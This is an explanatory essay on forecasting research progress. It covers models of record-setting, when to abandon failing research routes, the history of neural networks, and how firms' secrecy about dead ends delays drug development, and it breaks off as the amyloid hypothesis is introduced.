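To explain the findings, Yin and Wang built a model in which a solution has a very large number of components, each with a score between 0 and 1, and the total score is a weighted sum. With probability *p*, an innovator makes a radical reset, drawing a new random score for every component. Otherwise the innovator refines the best solution so far by redrawing only one component. If the new version is better, it sets a record, and the innovator moves on to another component at the next refinement. If it is worse, the innovator redraws the same component at the next refinement.

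Each success therefore makes another success more likely, because it moves the search to a component that nobody has refined yet. If that component scores 0.5, half of all redraws beat it, but if it scores 0.99, only one redraw in a hundred does, and the next success may take a long time. The probability that *w* redraws in a row fail to beat a score of *x* is *x*^*w*. Averaged over all starting scores, this is 1/(*w* + 1), so the waiting times have a heavy tail.

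The number of records follows from the average wait. If every attempt is a refinement, the average wait is the sum of the chances that it lasts beyond 0, 1, 2 and more attempts: 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on. No wait within a search of *n* attempts can be longer than *n*, so the sum stops at about ln *n*. One record every ln *n* attempts makes about *n*/ln *n* records in all. When a share *p* of attempts are resets, the count is approximately

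(1 − *p*) × *n*/ln *n* + *p* × ln *n*.

The second term comes from the resets and soon becomes negligible. The table compares this formula with the two baselines. The 20% in the last column is arbitrary.

| Attempts | Independent draws | Model with half resets | Constant 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 13 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 76 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 547 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | 36,198 | 200,000 |

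Yin and Wang stress that the model's main results do not depend on *p*. For the waits, this is because *p* cancels. Suppose *n* attempts have taken place and the last record came *Q* attempts ago. There have been about *pn* resets, and the next *w* attempts will include about *pw* more. By the rule for independent draws, the chance that none of those sets a record is *pn*/(*pn* + *pw*), or *n*/(*n* + *w*). The same reasoning applies to refinements of the current component, except that the count starts at the last record. Together they give

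chance of no record in the next *w* attempts ≈ *n*/(*n* + *w*) × *Q*/(*Q* + *w*).

The number of records depends on *p*. Halving the share of refinements halves the count at every stage, but the count still grows like *n*/ln *n*. Growth falls back to ln *n* only when every attempt is a reset. This may be why such different fields look alike, since they only need to have some refinement in common.

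The model makes two generous assumptions. The first is that innovators have an endless supply of fresh components, whereas the makers of a real device would eventually run out of parts that are easy to improve. The second is that luck in a reset matters more than all the refinements made so far, so a new design competes only with earlier new designs. But in the MATLAB contests, new designs rarely took the lead after the first day or two, because many people had already improved the leading entry.

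Miu and colleagues sorted the contest entries into "tweaks", which closely resembled the current leader, and "leaps", which did not. Tweaks outnumbered leaps by two or three to one overall, but by 16 to one among entries that set a record. A tweak was therefore five to eight times as likely as a leap to set a record. But leaps that set records improved the score about eleven times as much, on average, as tweaks that did. Leaps made up only one in 17 of the records but, on these averages, roughly 40% of the total improvement. A forecaster who counts records may therefore underestimate how much leaps contribute to progress.

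The same problem affects a test that Yin and Wang ran on these contests. Entries were visible throughout the early contests, but later ones hid them for the first two days. Since people can only refine a solution they can see, the model implies more records when entries are visible. The open phases had about 2.3 times as many records as hidden phases of the same length. But open access also encourages tiny changes to the leading entry, each of which counts as a record, so scores may not have risen 2.3 times as fast.

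### Repeated failure by the same people

These data combine the attempts of many people, but a forecaster may also want to know whether one team that keeps failing is making progress. In *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) followed individuals and organisations using 776,721 applications for a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health, the histories of 58,111 startups with venture capital, and 170,350 terrorist attacks. Success meant winning the grant, taking the company public or selling it for a high price, or, for terrorist groups, killing at least one person. People and organisations counted as unsuccessful if they had failed and then made no further attempt for at least five years.

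Attempts improved over a losing streak, although the evidence was weak for startups, but very long streaks were more common than luck would produce. Neither pure luck nor steady learning fits this pattern. If success were pure luck, the last failure before it would be no better than the first, and the lengths of losing streaks would follow an exponential distribution. Steady learning from failure would improve attempts, but it would also make streaks shorter than luck implies.

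Yin and colleagues explain the combination with another model built from components. For each component of a new attempt, people either make a new version or reuse the best one from their last *k* attempts, and they are more likely to replace weak versions. If *k* is too small, they lose good versions before they can build on them, and their performance stalls. When *k* is above a threshold, they keep good versions, so their performance improves and each new attempt takes less time. In one simulation, people stagnated when they drew only on their last attempt but kept improving when they drew on their last two.

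The two groups had failed about equally often before their last attempt. Among those with many failures, the two groups' first attempts were also about equally good. But those who later succeeded did better on the second attempt than on the first, and the time between their failures shrank, while the others showed neither change. The difference in timing was already visible after two failures for grants and startups, though the evidence was weaker for terrorist attacks. For grant applicants, the timing of the first three failures could be used to rank a future winner above a future non-winner about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

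This does not prove that learning caused the success. Applicants who are losing interest may also take longer over each new attempt and then stop, and the study would count them as unsuccessful. Yin and colleagues think it unlikely that the unsuccessful groups were putting their effort elsewhere, because all three pursuits involve risk and commitment, but a scientist can still move to other work. Whatever the cause, the number of failures was a poor guide to who would succeed, and whether attempts were getting better and coming faster was a more useful one.

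### Good short forecasts and poor long ones

The formula from Yin and Wang's model shows how much a forecaster can learn from the time since the last record. Suppose a task has had 1,000 attempts and the forecaster wants to know the chance of at least one record in the next 50.

| Attempts since the last record | Model | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 5% |
| 50 | 52% | 5% |
| 500 | 13% | 5% |

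When the last record is recent compared with the whole search, the model comes close to Lindy's law, under which a record that has stood for 50 attempts has about an even chance of standing for 50 more.

Over longer periods, the clustering makes forecasts worse. If records were independent events, a forecast of 145 records would have a typical error of about 12. In the model, 1,000 refinements also produce about 145 records on average, but the typical error is about 55 if the constants omitted from the formula are close to one. More attempts help only a little, since the typical error after a million refinements is still about 27% of the expected number, compared with 0.4% for independent events. In the real collections, the variance grew roughly as the square of the average, so the relative error hardly shrank.

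This happens because tasks that have the luck to start with a burst of records tend to stay ahead of those that stall early, even within the same field. The average pace of similar technologies is therefore weak evidence about any one of them. A forecaster can say with some confidence whether the next advance is likely to come soon, but should give a wide range for how far a field will get in the long run.

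### From attempts to years

These waits are all measured in attempts, and converting them to the dates forecasters want depends on how fast effort grows. Krug describes a model in which each period brings *a* times as many independent attempts as the one before. The chance of a record in each period then settles at (*a* − 1)/*a*. If attempts grow by 10% a year, it settles at about 9% a year. This yearly chance becomes constant, even though waits measured in attempts are heavy-tailed, because the growth in attempts exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of setting a record.

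That balance lasts only while the yearly number of attempts keeps growing. If that number stayed at its current level, the chance of a new record would be 8.3% in the first year, 4.8% in the tenth and 3.2% in the twentieth. Someone who extrapolated from the period of growth would expect the next record too soon.

Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues (2017), in *On the Records*, studied the dates of records in 171 series from sport, games, biology and technology. The waiting times between records clearly departed from an exponential distribution in about 35% of the series, and the researchers could not rule out an exponential distribution in the rest. In technology, records tended to come faster as time went on. Heavy tails are therefore less obvious when gaps are measured in years than in attempts, as one would expect if effort was growing.

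But heavy tails are also hard to detect in these data. The average series has only about 31 records, and Berdahl and colleagues excluded any with fewer than ten, which removes fields that stalled early. They also left out the time since the latest record, which may be the longest gap in a stalled field. Lists of records omit failed attempts, so they cannot show whether a decade without records was due to failure or little effort.

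### From records to first inventions

Every task in Yin and Wang's collections has a clear score, and some scores have a ceiling. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 tests of language models and found nearly half saturated, meaning that the best models scored close to the highest level seen and too close together to tell apart. Older tests were saturated more often. If nobody sets a new record on a saturated test, the test may have no room left for improvement, even while models are still getting better at other things.

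The first working version of a technology also differs from a record because its target stays fixed. Suppose materials scientists want a room-temperature superconductor, and each new material is an independent draw with the same chance of success. The hazard rate is then constant, however many materials have already failed. Records from the same draws become rarer over time, because each record raises the level that the next one must beat. Heavy-tailed gaps between records therefore do not prove that first inventions have heavy-tailed waits. A forecaster who does not know the chance per draw will still have a heavy-tailed forecast, as in the worked example.

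Some inventors can measure their progress toward a first success. The Wright brothers could measure lift, and Bosch's team could time how long a steel tube lasted before it burst. In such cases the work may resemble one of Yin and Wang's contests, with bursts of improvement separated by long gaps. The physicists who bombarded uranium had no such measure, and none of their results looked closer to a chain reaction than earlier ones.

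## How long should a researcher stay with a route that is not working?

A researcher who cannot measure progress, like the physicists who bombarded uranium, has only failures to go on. Those failures may mean that the route is a dead end and the researcher should leave it, or that the problem is so hard that even a sound route takes many years and leaving would be a mistake. Wu (2026) built an economic model of this choice in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*.

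### A bad route or a hard problem

The researcher in Wu's model wants a single breakthrough as early as possible and has a fixed amount of effort available at each moment. Starting a new approach takes a fixed amount of resources, such as the mental effort to think it up or the money to set up a project. Every approach has the same chance of being valid, independently of the others, and nobody can see which ones are valid. Only work on a valid approach can succeed, and it does so at a constant hazard rate, which is high if the problem is easy and low if it is hard. The researcher does not know how hard the problem is, but the difficulty is the same for every approach.

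Suppose each approach has a 30% chance of being valid, and a valid one succeeds at a rate of 1 a year if the problem is easy and 0.1 a year if it is hard. If 1,000 approaches to easy problems and 1,000 to hard ones each get three years of work, only about 15 of the 300 valid approaches to easy problems will still have produced nothing, along with all 700 flawed ones. So if the problem is known to be easy, an approach that has produced nothing has a 15 in 715 chance of being valid, or about 2%. Among the hard problems, 222 of the 300 valid approaches will still have produced nothing, so the chance is 222 in 922, or 24%. Someone who began by thinking easy and hard equally likely should pool the two groups, which gives 237 valid approaches among the 1,637 that have produced nothing, or about 14%.

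If the difficulty is known, the success rate is λ and the initial chance of validity is ν, then the chance that an approach is valid after *K* fruitless years is

ν*e*^(−λ*K*) / (ν*e*^(−λ*K*) + 1 − ν).

The table applies this to the example.

| Fruitless years | Chance valid, problem known to be easy | Chance valid, problem known to be hard | Chance valid, difficulty unknown | Chance that the problem is hard |
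|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| 1 | 14% | 28% | 21% | 55% |
| 3 | 2% | 24% | 14% | 56% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 14% | 7% | 54% |
| 30 | under 0.1% | 2% | 1% | 51% |

Because all the approaches share the same difficulty, work on one changes what the researcher should believe about the rest. If the researcher spends three years on a second approach and fails again, the chance that the problem is hard rises from 56% to 62%. The chance that the first approach is valid also rises, from 14.5% to 15.8%, even without further work on it, because difficulty now explains more of its failure. Untried approaches become less attractive because their expected success rate falls from 14.8% to 13.1% a year, though each still has a 30% chance of being valid.

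### When to leave and when to return

If the researcher knows how hard the problem is, the best policy is to work on one approach for a fixed time, then switch to a new one and never go back. Work on later approaches reveals nothing about the earlier ones, and each new approach looks as promising as the last one did at first. If a new approach costs a tenth of what success is worth, and the researcher discounts the future at 5% a year, Wu's formulas give 2.3 years per approach for the easy problem and 17.2 years for the hard one. Researchers should stay longer when new approaches cost more, and leave sooner when valid approaches succeed faster.

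If the difficulty is unknown, the best policy does have the researcher go back to a route they left earlier. With the same costs, the policy is as follows until a route works.

| Years | What the researcher works on |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4.5 | The first approach |
| 4.5 to 9.1 | The second approach |
| 9.1 to 11.3 | The first and second, in equal shares |
| 11.3 to 17.0 | A third approach |
| 17.0 to 20.6 | All three, in equal shares |

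At year 4.5 a new approach just becomes worth starting. By year 9.1 the second approach has failed for as long as the first had, and the problem looks harder. A third approach would now be less worthwhile than the second was, so the researcher returns to the first two. The researcher always works on the approaches that have received the least effort, because those are the most likely to be valid. The effort each approach must receive before the researcher tries something new rises from 4.5 years to 5.7 and then 6.9. It always stays between the 2.3 years that suit an easy problem and the 17.2 that suit a hard one.

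How much it is worth returning to earlier approaches depends on how much faster valid approaches succeed on easy problems than on hard ones. In one of Wu's examples, they succeed only twice as fast. The researcher spends 1.06 units of time on each of the first two approaches, then returns to them for only 0.13 units in total before starting a third.

If a hard problem is slow to solve but not impossible, the researcher never stops starting new approaches, even if they would not have begun had they known the problem was hard. This is because the chance that the problem is hard, shown in the last column of the first table, rises at first but then drifts back to 50%. An approach that has failed for thirty years is almost certainly flawed, and failures on a flawed approach are not evidence of how hard the problem is. If a hard problem is impossible, the researcher starts only a limited number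 of approaches and then keeps working on those.

Wu also notes that returning to an old approach can make sense even when everyone knows how hard the problem is. If approaches differ in promise and researchers try the best ones first, the remaining ones get steadily worse. So a forecaster who sees researchers return to an old idea can't conclude that they now think the problem is harder, because they may just have run out of good new ideas.

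### Why a funded team may explore too little

So far the researcher has paid for each new approach and kept the whole reward. Wu also considers an entrepreneur who bears the full cost of opening new approaches but shares the reward with an investor. The investor cannot see which approaches the entrepreneur is working on. Both want success as soon as possible, but they disagree about how to look for it. The entrepreneur stays too long with each approach and tries too few.

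With half the reward, a new approach costs the entrepreneur twice as much relative to the payoff from success. In the easy version of the example, the time spent on each approach rises from 2.3 to 3.6 years. The team therefore shifts towards exploitation, as March's organisations do, even though it understands the odds perfectly.

An investor can partly correct this by offering the entrepreneur a larger share for early success, because new approaches opened early raise the chance of success in every later period. If the difficulty is known, the share therefore falls over time in the best contract Wu finds. If the difficulty is unknown, the entrepreneur becomes discouraged as failures accumulate, and the investor may have to raise the share for a while to keep the search broad.

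These results apply only where the team itself bears the cost of new approaches. A grant that pays for new equipment and staff time removes much of that cost. A scientist with such a grant could still explore too little, for instance to protect a reputation built on one approach, but the model does not cover that problem.

### Searches that never stop

In Benkert and Letina's model too, the search continues until success, which may never come, but this result rests on different assumptions.

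| | Wu's model | Benkert and Letina's model |
|---|---|---|
| How many approaches can work | Any number | At most one |
| What a failed test shows | The approach is less likely to be valid | The approach is a dead end |
| Effect of failure on untried approaches | Their expected success rate falls | Each becomes likelier to be the right one |
| Cost of the next approach | Always the same | Rises without limit |
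| Can the goal be impossible? | Only if a hard problem has a success rate of zero | Yes |

The crucial assumption is that at most one project works. Under that assumption, each failure makes the researcher more pessimistic about the goal but more optimistic about the next test. In the earlier case, the chance of feasibility falls from 50% to one in three once half the projects have failed. If those projects are divided into 100 equal groups, each group starts with a 0.5% chance of containing the working project, and by the halfway point each remaining group has a 0.67% chance. After 90 groups have failed, the chance of feasibility is down to 9%, while each remaining group's chance is up to 0.91%.

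That is why no stopping point can be the best one. A researcher planning a final round of tests would include every project worth its cost, so the last one would only just break even. If the whole round failed, the next project would cost almost the same but be more likely to work, so it would be worth testing too. The rising costs prevent the researcher from ever finishing the list. If costs had a low enough ceiling, the researcher could test every project in a finite time and stop with a definite answer.

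The search does slow down, however, because each further project costs more. The researcher tests fewer projects in each period, and the pace eventually approaches zero. Benkert and Letina therefore recommend tracking how intensely people search as well as whether they search at all. They also criticise a proposal by McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler to set an "alarm clock" that ends a project on a fixed date. An outsider may mistake a rational search for stubbornness and stop it too soon.

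Their argument has less force when someone else is paying. The researcher in the model slows down because they bear the rising costs, but a researcher whose salary depends on the project has a reason to continue even when success is unlikely. *Timing Technology* quotes Palmer Luckey, who founded the virtual reality company Oculus, as saying that academics kept working on headsets that were not good enough because nobody wants to publish a paper concluding that their field should have no jobs for twenty years. Outsiders can't easily tell this from a rational search, so experts' continued work on something is weak evidence that it can be done.

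### Neural networks, dropped and revived

Neural networks fell out of favour twice and now dominate AI, so they are a good test of the idea that researchers should return to routes they have left. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt proposed the perceptron, a machine that recognises patterns. It computes many simple features of a picture, multiplies each by a weight, and answers yes if the total passes a threshold. It learns by changing the weights.

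*Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) reports that perhaps a hundred groups experimented with perceptrons. The results were "generally disappointing, and the explanations inconclusive". The machines did well on very simple problems but much worse on harder ones, and making them bigger or running them for longer seldom helped much. Researchers could not tell from these results whether the route was bad or the problem was hard.

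Minsky and Papert settled part of the question with mathematics. For example, they proved that a perceptron cannot tell whether a figure is all in one piece if each of the perceptron's features covers only a small area. For some long figures in two pieces, a change at either end alone would join the pieces, but making both changes would leave the figure in two pieces. No feature covers both ends, so each change adds the same amount to the perceptron's total whether or not the other has been made. If either change alone lifts the total past the threshold for answering "one piece", both together lift it further, and the perceptron wrongly gives that answer. More computing power or training cannot help, so this kind of perceptron is a dead end for this task.

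For networks with several layers, however, the two authors gave their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", but called it an important research problem to explain or reject that judgment (quoted in Quotewise). O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the judgment the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That is harsh, because the two authors presented it as a guess, though many later readers may have missed this.

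Interest returned in the 1980s, when several groups found that backpropagation could train networks with more than one layer. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts the weights accordingly. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used it to train convolutional networks, which detect the same features anywhere in an image. But networks with many layers still trained badly. In a prologue to the reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) recall that many researchers thought it too difficult to train such networks from random starting weights. They write that this conclusion was wrong and that the networks needed far more labelled data and computation than anyone had then.

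| What was missing | What supplied it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A way to train several layers | Backpropagation | 1980s |
| Cheap parallel computing | Graphics chips, and Nvidia's CUDA platform for using them outside graphics | 2000s, CUDA from 2006 |
| Enough labelled examples | ImageNet, a collection of over 15 million labelled images | 2009 |
| Faster training with less memorising of examples | Simpler artificial neurons, and "dropout", which switches off half of some layers' neurons at random | By 2012 |

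In 2012 Krizhevsky's network won an image recognition contest. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. A single network of this kind learned from 1.2 million images in five to six days on two graphics chips. Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) reports that such chips could speed up learning by a factor of 50 or more. Without them, at that ratio, the same training would have taken about nine months, making it very hard for researchers to try one design after another.

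Accounts differ on what mattered most. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) blames the delay mainly on hardware. Ordinary processors handled instructions one at a time and spent too long moving data to and from memory. Engineers did build special machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but many of these suited rival methods based on logic, and none had enough customers to survive, whereas video gamers bought graphics chips. Krizhevsky and colleagues instead call the labelled images "the essential missing ingredient". The chips and the images became available within a few years of each other, so we cannot tell from history how far either would have got alone.

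*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes how researchers kept to small models because they misapplied statistical learning theory and concluded that large networks would inevitably memorise their examples instead of learning general rules. Like the rule about crystal defects that led most laboratories away from gallium nitride, this conclusion seemed a good reason not to test the route that worked.

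The neural network case supports Wu's account of ambiguous failure better than it supports the account of why people return to an approach. In the model, the approaches never change, and a researcher goes back to one because failures elsewhere have made the whole problem look harder. In this case, researchers revived a modified approach, with new training methods and far more computing power and data than the original small networks had. Most of the computing power came from an industry that had no interest in neural networks.

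### Waiting for the ripe time

*Timing Technology* explains such revivals by arguing that a failed idea can be correct but premature. It goes unused until other fields supply what it needs, and then it may succeed quickly. The essay borrows the term "ripe time" from the AI researcher Donald Michie, who applied it to Charles Babbage. Babbage designed a programmable mechanical computer in 1837 but had trouble getting parts made precisely enough. According to Hooker, the technology to build such a machine arrived only during the Second World War, when engineers adapted vacuum tubes from radio and radar. By then people had to rediscover several of Babbage's ideas.

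The neuroscientist Edward Boyden looks through old failures for ideas that progress elsewhere may have made workable. He calls this method "failure rebooting" and credits it with two laboratory techniques, optogenetics and expansion microscopy.

If people know what is missing and how fast it is improving, they can estimate the ripe time. *Timing Technology* estimates that AI researchers around 1970 had at least a million times less computing power than deep learning turned out to need. A millionfold increase takes about twenty doublings. Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, and at that pace twenty doublings take forty years, until about 2010. This is close to 2012 partly by luck, since the shortfall is a rough estimate made in hindsight. Nobody in 1970 could have made this calculation with any confidence, because nobody knew the shortfall.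 Michie reported at the time that AI researchers broadly agreed that hardware was not the main obstacle.

People can also fail to notice that an idea has become workable. Luckey believes that someone could have built his virtual reality headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, but that nobody was paying attention. *Timing Technology* suggests that investors retry a good idea at growing intervals, for example after 2.5 years, then 5, 10 and 20 more. This takes four attempts in 37.5 years, compared with fifteen at a steady 2.5-year interval, but the longer gaps can cause delays. An idea that became workable just after the second retry, 7.5 years in, would wait nearly ten years for the third.

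Growing intervals between retries make most sense if each failure makes the idea look worse. If the missing ingredient is improving steadily, it is better to time the retries by its progress. The essay also suggests trying again whenever the cost of computing falls tenfold. Waiting is risky too, because an attempt can succeed for reasons nobody foresaw. Guglielmo Marconi's attempt to send radio signals across the Atlantic looked doomed because radio waves travel in straight lines and the Earth is curved. It worked because a layer of the upper atmosphere, then unknown, reflects the waves back down.

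Almost no failure can count against the ripe-time argument, because an idea that has not worked may still work when its time comes. Any success is taken to show that the idea's time had come. The examples are also subject to survivorship bias. The argument is useful to a forecaster only when someone can name the missing ingredient in advance and measure how far away it is.

### Calling a route dead

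Even a researcher who follows the best policy in Wu's model will abandon some sound approaches. In the worked example, the researcher leaves the first approach after 4.5 years, when it still has a 12% chance of being sound, because a new approach offers better odds. If the problem is hard, about 64% of sound approaches will have produced nothing by that point, compared with 1% if it is easy. After 20.6 years and three approaches tried without success, there is still a 29% chance that at least one of the three is sound.

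These percentages depend on the starting assumptions, and real researchers rarely know how often approaches in their field are valid or how much slower progress on a hard problem would be. Leaving a route can still be sensible under that uncertainty, but a forecaster should not treat it as proof that the route cannot work. People who call large language models a dead end are also making a forecast that could be wrong.

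A proof or a well-tested physical law can justify more confidence that a route is a dead end, but only for the exact route it covers. Minsky and Papert's theorem still holds for perceptrons with small local features, and silicon carbide still loses most of its electrons' energy as heat. The mistake about neural networks came from applying a conclusion about one design to a whole family. A forecaster who hears that a route is a dead end should therefore ask how broadly the speaker defines the route, and whether the evidence is a proof or a series of failures under conditions that may have changed since.

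## Why do rival teams repeat the same dead ends?

A researcher with no rivals knows which routes have already failed, but rival teams often don't know what the others have tried. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for eight years and published an old paper every six months so that colleagues would not guess his project. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, contrast this with the Polymath Project, in which the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited others to work on an unsolved problem on his blog. Twenty-seven people posted more than 800 comments, including wrong turns, and solved a more general version of the problem in 37 days. Because the two problems were different, comparing them can't show how much time openness saves, so Akcigit and Liu built a model of the losses secrecy causes.

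### Why a firm hides a dead end

In the model, two firms start on the same risky approach, which leads either to a valuable drug or to a dead end. There is also a safe approach, which is certain to lead to a less valuable product. The first firm to finish a product gets its whole value. Each firm makes discoveries at a constant hazard rate, which is higher for one firm than the other. A discovery on the risky approach reveals whether it leads to a drug or a dead end. Both kinds of discovery arrive at the same rate, so a firm learns nothing about the approach from its own lack of results. Successes are public because the winner patents them, but a firm can't see a rival's dead end or which approach the rival is working on.

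Akcigit and Liu chose figures to resemble drug development. The risky approach has a one in six chance of being sound. The drug is worth $1.4 billion and the safe product $87 million. The faster firm makes discoveries at a rate of 6.5% a month and the slower firm at 2.6%.

A firm that finds the dead end moves to the safe approach. If the slower firm finds it first and tells its rival, the rival moves too, and the slower firm can expect to earn only $6.6 million from the safe product. If it keeps quiet, it can expect $11.1 million, because it has the safe approach to itself until the rival also finds the dead end. Meanwhile, the rival keeps working on an approach that cannot succeed. The uninformed firm wastes an average of 9.6 months if it is the slower one and 11.4 months if it is the faster one.

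Secrecy can also lead a firm to abandon a sound approach. In 6,000 hypothetical races where the slower firm has found nothing after 36 months, the approach is sound in 1,000, and the faster firm has patented the drug in all but 96 of those. The approach is a dead end in the other 5,000, and in 1,609 of those the faster firm has announced nothing, usually because it has found the dead end and quietly moved on. If the slower firm has seen no announcement, the chance that the approach is sound is therefore 96 in 1,705, or 5.6%.

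At that point, a discovery on the risky approach is worth 5.6% of $1.4 billion on average, or $79 million, plus about $8 million for the chance to compete for the safe product afterwards. The total matches the $87 million from the safe product, so the slower firm switches. The faster firm keeps pursuing the risky approach until it makes a discovery, because a slow rival's failure to find anything is weaker evidence of a dead end than a fast rival's.

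| | Firms hide dead ends | Firms share dead ends |
|---|---|---|
| Slower firm's time on each risky approach | 16.1 months | 10.9 months |
| Faster firm's time on each risky approach | 13.8 months | 10.9 months |
| Work on risky approaches per successful drug, both firms combined | 14.9 years | 11 years |
| Cost per successful drug | $499 million | $382 million |

Since the two firms work in parallel, the extra four years of work add about two years to the calendar. Almost all of this delay comes from staying too long on dead ends. With these figures, if the approach is sound, the firms find the drug after 11.2 months on average, compared with 11.0 months if they share what they learn.

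Citing an industry report, Akcigit and Liu write that repeated failures account for most of the time and money spent on drug development. In their own example, sharing failures saves only about a quarter of the time and money.

### Paying for dead ends

Firms could in principle sell each other information about their failures, but a buyer can't judge the information without seeing it, and has no reason to pay afterwards. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962. Akcigit and Liu therefore propose a mediator. Both firms deposit money, and the first to prove that the risky approach is a dead end collects a payment from the other. The payments must be large enough that neither firm gains by delaying its report or by leaving the scheme without reporting a dead end it has found, and balanced so that both firms want to join.

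In the model, paying firms to report dead ends recovers the entire loss. If the safe product brings a net return of $10 million, a payment of $4.7 million to the slower firm or $1.8 million to the faster one saves $22 million. The slower firm needs more because its report brings a stronger competitor to the safe approach. If the net return is only $1, secrecy still reduces the value of the research by 12%, and a payment of 50 cents to the slower firm or 20 cents to the faster one prevents this. This odd result follows from the assumption that firms otherwise gain nothing by reporting. A real firm with even a slight reason to be open might report without being paid.

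Akcigit and Liu don't present the scheme as practical, because the right payments depend on details that no mediator would know. The scheme also requires firms to prove that an approach is a dead end. Researchers can sincerely report a dead end and be wrong, as happened with neural networks. The payment would then reward them for turning rivals away from a sound approach.

### A test with patents

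A change in US law let economists measure whether openness reduces duplication. Under the American Inventors Protection Act, the patent office began publishing applications 18 months after filing instead of waiting until it granted the patent. The rule covered applications filed on or after 29 November 2000, although inventors who sought no foreign patent could opt out.

Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, measured duplication by counting rejections. An earlier patent "blocks" a later application when an examiner rejects a claim because the earlier patent already covers the idea or makes it obvious. If inventors read published applications and avoid repeating what others have done, patents filed under the new rule should block fewer later applications. The researchers made three comparisons.

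| Comparison | Fall in US rejections | Fall in European rejections |
|---|---|---|
| US patents with no foreign version, filed in the month before and the month after the change | 10–13% | 5–10% |
| US and European patents on the same invention | Not measured | 7% |
| US patents with and without a foreign version | 4–5% | 3–4% |

The last comparison probably understates the effect, because patents with a foreign version also blocked fewer applications after the change. Lück and colleagues also checked patents whose inventors had opted out and so kept their applications secret. These patents showed no significant fall in blocked applications compared with similar patents from before the change. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, studied the same law and also found less overlap between very similar patents. Overlap between more distant patents increased,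 which suggests that inventors were also picking up ideas from other fields.

Fewer rejections don't necessarily mean less repeated research. Inventors may have done the same work but left out claims they now knew would fail. Lück and colleagues found no drop in research spending, which is consistent with either repeated work or firms moving their money to new projects. The study shows that rivals duplicate fewer successes when they can see them sooner, but patents describe things that work, so an inventor who reads one learns little about the approaches that failed before it.

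### Failures that stay in the drawer

Clinical trials provide more direct evidence, since regulators now require companies to report failures too. When reporting is voluntary, companies hide more results if competition is stronger. Kao (2022), in *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition*, found that when regulators approved a promising rival drug, companies working on the same disease became 13% less likely to report their own trial results.

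In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tightened its reporting rules. Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, studied the effect on phase 2 trials, which test whether a drug works in a few hundred patients. The share of unsuccessful trials that companies reported within two years rose from 60% to 75%. But the median trial also took longer, about 900 days instead of 700, and companies became slower to start phase 2 after finishing phase 1. They seem to have been waiting to learn from one another's results. Rising costs could explain part of the slowdown, but companies held back most when related trials had finished and not yet reported, and this pattern appeared only after the rule changed.

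Compulsory disclosure reduces the delay from repeating dead ends, but it may add delay by giving companies a reason to wait for their rivals. When a company pays for a trial that fails, its rivals learn from the result without paying. Akcigit and Liu's payments would reduce this problem, but the FDA's rule includes no payment. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* that after an earlier reporting law, in 2007, companies suspended more drug projects and started fewer new ones, mainly because they learned from rivals' failures. Some of the suspended projects were presumably dead ends, but others may have been sound.

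Academic researchers have fewer trade secrets to protect, but journals prefer positive results. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a comparison in psychology, where 96% of results in ordinary papers were positive, but only 44% were when journals agreed to publish a study before anyone knew the results. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe the same problem in machine learning, where researchers tend to drop a new method if it doesn't beat the best existing one. Others then spend computing time on similar ideas without knowing about the earlier failure.

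Lee argues that leaving failures unpublished used to make sense because finding a relevant one in the literature was harder than repeating the experiment. Language models can now search and compare huge numbers of records, so published failures would be useful to other researchers. They could also correct the models, which are trained on papers in which most experiments succeed and may overestimate the chance that a new one will succeed. Lee proposes testing for this bias by asking models to predict the results of completed clinical trials, but has not run the test.

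The argument addresses the difficulty of finding failures better than the reasons for hiding them. Lee acknowledges that it doesn't explain how to persuade competitors to publish, and the firms in Akcigit and Liu's model would stay silent even if failures were easy to find. Lee also warns against mixing failures caused by bad methods with sound experiments that found no effect, because a model that treats a badly run experiment as a dead end could steer researchers away from something that works.

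### The 85% figure

Lee repeats a widely quoted estimate that 85% of research investment is avoidably wasted. It comes from a 2009 *Lancet* article on medical research by Iain Chalmers and Paul Glasziou. They estimated that about half of the value is lost when researchers design a study badly or ignore earlier evidence, about half of the remainder when they fail to publish it, and about half of what is left when they publish a report that others can't use. That leaves 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the value, a loss of more than 85%.

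The result is sensitive to the rough assumption that half survives each stage. If two-thirds did, the loss would be about 70%. More importantly for forecasters, the estimate doesn't measure how often teams repeat one another's dead ends. Even a new, well-chosen experiment counts as wasted if its report leaves out essential details.

### Alzheimer's disease and the amyloid hypothesis

Rival teams can also crowd into one approach even when its failures are public. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that Alzheimer's disease begins when a protein fragment called amyloid-beta builds up in the brain, where it forms plaques. Most of the largest trials since 2010 have tested drugs that target amyloid.

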